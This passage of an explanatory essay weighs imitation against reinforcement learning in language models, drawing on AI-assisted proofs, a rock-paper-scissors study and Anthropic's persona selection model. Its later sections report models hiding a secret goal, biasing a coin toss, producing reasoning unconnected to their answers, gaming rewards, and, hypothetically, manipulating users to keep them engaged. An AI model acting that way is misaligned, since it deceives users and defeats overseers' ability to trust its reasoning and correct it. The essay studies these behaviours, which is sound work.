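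In Alpöge's account, the method carries out an old strategy in an unfamiliar way. He describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on *multiplicity*, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes ten times at every point of a set, the set has at most ten points. Multiplicity is easy to work with for polynomials because they can be differentiated, but there is no equally convenient operation for whole numbers.

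The substitute is a chain of *theta lifts*, an established technique for transferring highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift imitates one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand for numbers up to a million. Alpöge singles out this length as the detail that will astonish other mathematicians. Specialists can recognise Stepanov's plan and the theta lifts, but using so many lifts to replace multiplicity appears to be new.

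People guided this work far more than they guided the unit distance proof. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, more than six weeks before the announcement. He had been combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and he steered the work toward the corresponding case of the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A mathematician's judgement therefore guided this search along with the prior from human text, and the published record does not separate the two contributions.

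Alpöge's description is also limited as evidence, because he says that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics and that parts of his timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude that might make no sense. He expects much shorter arguments soon. Five days after the announcement, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. The length of the first version is therefore poor evidence that the ideas are beyond people. Nobody can say with confidence how strange the argument is until specialists have written it out in ordinary mathematics.

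### Record curves from a 2006 technique

A record can also be broken without a new idea. An *elliptic curve* is given by an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Its *rank* is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare.

| Date | Rank at least | Found by |
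|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| August 2026 | 30, then 31 | Claude, with Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| By November 2026 | 32 | Two groups, three curves in all |

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* posed rank 30 as a challenge for AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a particular geometric surface to produce curves of unusually high rank. Epoch AI had hoped that a solution would come from a useful new idea, which was reasonable given that the previous record had taken eighteen years to improve by one. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist prominent in the AI-assisted search, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves, three of which have rank at least 32.

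Elkies's surface guides this search much as a prior guides AlphaGo's. Li has found several other useful surfaces since August, so the search has begun to move beyond Elkies's surface. Still, Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, sees no sign that any human or computer has a method for producing arbitrarily high ranks. He had half expected someone to advertise such a method by setting a new record every week, but the records did not come.

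### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

Evidence from proofs is skewed towards unusual successes, so ordinary play gives a better picture of a model's habits. A simple game also allows those habits to be compared with people's under nearly the same conditions. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, using rock-paper-scissors played for 300 rounds against the same opponent. A perfectly random player cannot be exploited but cannot exploit anyone either, so a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves to win consistently.

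The human data came from an earlier study where 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 kinds of bot. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's play and tried to counter them. Players gained 3 points for a win, got nothing for a tie, and lost 1 point for a loss. Wang and colleagues gave the same task to four language models, with instructions based on those given to people, and collected 90,000 choices from each.

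The researchers then searched for short computer programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs and keeps the better ones, and it scored candidates on accuracy and simplicity. For each kind of player, they studied the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. All of these programs learned which moves had worked and kept some record of the opponent's habits, but they differed mainly in the size of that record.

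| Player | Record of the opponent in the fitted program | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows a given previous move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | A table with one further dimension | 27 |

Suppose an opponent usually cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Each move occurs a third of the time, so overall frequencies don't help predict the next one. A record of which move follows which will soon predict it about 90% of the time. The program fitted to people could still learn to beat this opponent, because it also remembered which replies had worked after each combination of moves, but it would have to find those replies by trying them. The program fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro also learned from what its other options would have scored.

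The win rates are consistent with this. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 found the patterns sooner than people did and won more often overall, although people eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed-rule bots. GPT OSS 120B did worse as the game went on. None of the players could exploit the most complex fixed-rule bot. Programs fitted to the three stronger models predicted one another's play well. The program fitted to people predicted the models' play significantly less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's play significantly less well than the human program did.

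Training on human text evidently does not guarantee human-like play, even in a game most people know. But the models' strategy is a familiar one. Anyone who kept written notes on an opponent would think of recording which moves follow which, and the program fitted to the Gemini models shares a human tendency to repeat a move. The difference may come largely from memory, since the models appear to have had the growing record of the game in their prompts, while people saw the latest result and had to remember the rest. The program fitted to human play also describes an average player, and Wang and colleagues expect experts to keep better track of their opponents.

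The study tested no base models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the difference. Earlier work on a ten-round version found that GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 played worse than people. Models have therefore passed human performance rather than settling at it, as one would expect if they were getting better at finding patterns and not at imitating players. The fitted programs are compact predictions of behaviour, but they may not describe what happens inside a model or a person, because different mechanisms can produce the same moves.

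### Counting the bits

Steven Byrnes, who holds that only imitation makes an AI mild by default (see the dispute about random plans), argued in July 2026 that language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation. He wrote that if reinforcement learning is an elephant in the room, imitation is Mount Everest, though he did not deny that reinforcement learning makes a great practical difference.

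Part of Byrnes's case is that reinforcement learning conveys far less information than imitation. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a checker marks the answer right or wrong. The mark conveys at most one bit on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. In imitation, the model learns from every token, so a text of the same length would convey 10,000 bits if each token conveyed just one. Byrnes suggests that even if reinforcement learning took half of all training computation, it might supply only about 0.01% of the information.

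He also gives an invented example in which a random string of text has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of accomplishing some task. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Each doubling of the probability counts as one "bit of selection", so a factor of ten is worth 3.32 bits. Imitation raises the probability by 97 factors of ten, or 322 bits, and reinforcement learning multiplies it by 900, or 9.8 bits. Imitation therefore supplies 97% of the total.

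However, the proportion depends heavily on the starting point. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is the chance of randomly typing one particular 20-token answer when each position has 100,000 possible tokens. For a 40-token answer, imitation's contribution would rise to 654 bits, while reinforcement learning's would stay at 10. Much of imitation's measured contribution is the ability to write sentences at all, which every later strategy needs but which does not determine the choice among them.

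A large number of bits does not establish a new strategy either, because bits of selection measure how much more probable success has become, not what the successful solution looks like. Byrnes's own example resembles the ten-step proof but is twice as long, and raising the chance of each step from 10% to 95% is worth 65 bits. Yet he reasonably denies that this is a new way of solving the problem.

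Readers of Byrnes's argument also objected that some bits of information matter far more than others. Knowing what a particular Norwegian bakery is known for has almost no effect on how a model plans, whereas its goals and general methods of reasoning might take very little information and affect everything it does. In mathematics, for example, Gowers's first hint settled a single choice between proving and disproving, and that redirected the whole search. Byrnes agreed about the bakery but replied that text also teaches goal-like behaviour. A model that has learned to continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat will act on that pattern once it has tools.

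Another reader asked why companies would use so much computation on reinforcement learning if it conveyed so little information. Byrnes answered that companies badly want the small change it makes, and that at the frontier there is no stronger model to imitate. The amount of information in a reward is also a poor guide to how much a network changes. When a successful attempt earns a reward, training raises the probability of every token in that attempt, much as imitation would, even though the reward carried only one bit.

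### What readable reasoning can establish

Byrnes's other main evidence is that models' written reasoning remains mostly readable. Rewards that depend only on the answer do nothing directly to keep the reasoning in ordinary language. He argues that if training with such rewards had transformed a model completely, its reasoning should have drifted toward something like random tokens. The reasoning behind the unit distance proof is far from random. In one passage, the model observes in plain English that the enormous degree of certain constructions might be a source of counterexamples, and concludes that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

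The written reasoning of some recent models has drifted from ordinary human language. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero mixed languages while it reasoned. The company had trained this model by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. For the later R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research the same year, some passages of o3's reasoning repeated words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in ways that didn't fit their ordinary meanings, though the passages around them were easy to read.

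The DeepSeek case also weakens the inference that readable text means weak reinforcement learning, because the developer had rewarded readability. Language may also be an efficient medium for reasoning, or hard to replace because a model that reasons in text has to express its intermediate results in words. Any of these would keep the reasoning readable even if training had greatly changed how the model chose its next step.

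Another reply is that familiar words can express unfamiliar thinking. A mathematician may reach a new idea through a vague impression that fits no existing concept, then write it down in standard terms. A model's text could likewise be compressed, incomplete or unconnected to what produced the answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a small example of readable reasoning that did not determine the reply. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was correct, then began its answer by saying that it was not.

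Byrnes accepts that models whose reasoning stays legible can use some new ideas, but he claims they can't be totally transformed. He compares a teenager in a first number theory course with the same person years later as a research mathematician, whose notes would baffle the teenager even where they were written in words. The gap between a base model and its trained version looks much smaller. He does not rule out reinforcement learning producing such a leap in principle, since AlphaGo Zero made a comparable one in three days.

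He applied the same test to the unit distance proof. Mathematicians with the right background could fit it into what they knew almost at once, more like learning a single fact than a new subject. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later and may be a harder case. It will support his view if specialists can soon restate it in a few dozen pages of known theory, and count against it if they have to develop new theory to understand the proof. Alpöge's part in the work would complicate either conclusion.

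### Human-like characters after training

Marks and colleagues, all at Anthropic, make a related claim in their persona selection model, which is that later training mostly refines the Assistant, the character that users meet. Some of their best evidence is behaviour that later training would not be expected to produce. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about dangerous AI.

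Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that models reuse patterns learned from human writing. Patterns of activity that represent traits such as sarcasm or secrecy in that writing also affect the Assistant's behaviour when researchers artificially strengthen them. Later training creates some new patterns, but these made up under 1% of the total in one study. Marks and colleagues caution that the reused patterns may be easier to interpret, so researchers may be overlooking others.

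The theory predicts human-like intentions more than human-like execution. It is compatible with the rock-paper-scissors results because a human-like character could keep better records than a person. It also allows for errors that few people would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to the network's failed attempts to portray the character. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could count as a faulty portrayal.

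One experiment is evidence against the strictest version, in which a trained model only predicts text and all its goals belong to the character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a harmless task and a harmful one. It made the coin land on the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model was typically near an even split. The trained model's preferences thus affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

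Marks and colleagues do not know how complete their theory is. They accept that AlphaZero-style training produces goal-directed behaviour with no human character behind it, and expect that scaling up reinforcement learning greatly could produce more such behaviour in language models. Models might also find it hard to adapt a character to tasks far from anything in human text, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. They had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew substantially. They make no firm prediction about whether written reasoning will stay legible, because it is unclear whether models treat that text as the Assistant's thoughts or only as intermediate work.

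Byrnes expects strong reinforcement learning to break the pattern because, in his view, it rewards relentlessly pursuing a high score by any available means. He thinks more of it weakens whatever mildness a model learned from people. He contrasts recent models' gaming with Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says was trained by imitation alone and misbehaved in a recognisably human way. He admits he can't say how fast this weakening happens. The wide spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that it depends on far more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

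Human-like characters could also persist while something else directs them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users talking, which might learn a simple mechanism that switches characters whenever the user seems bored. Each character would behave like a person and none would aim to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would pursue that goal.
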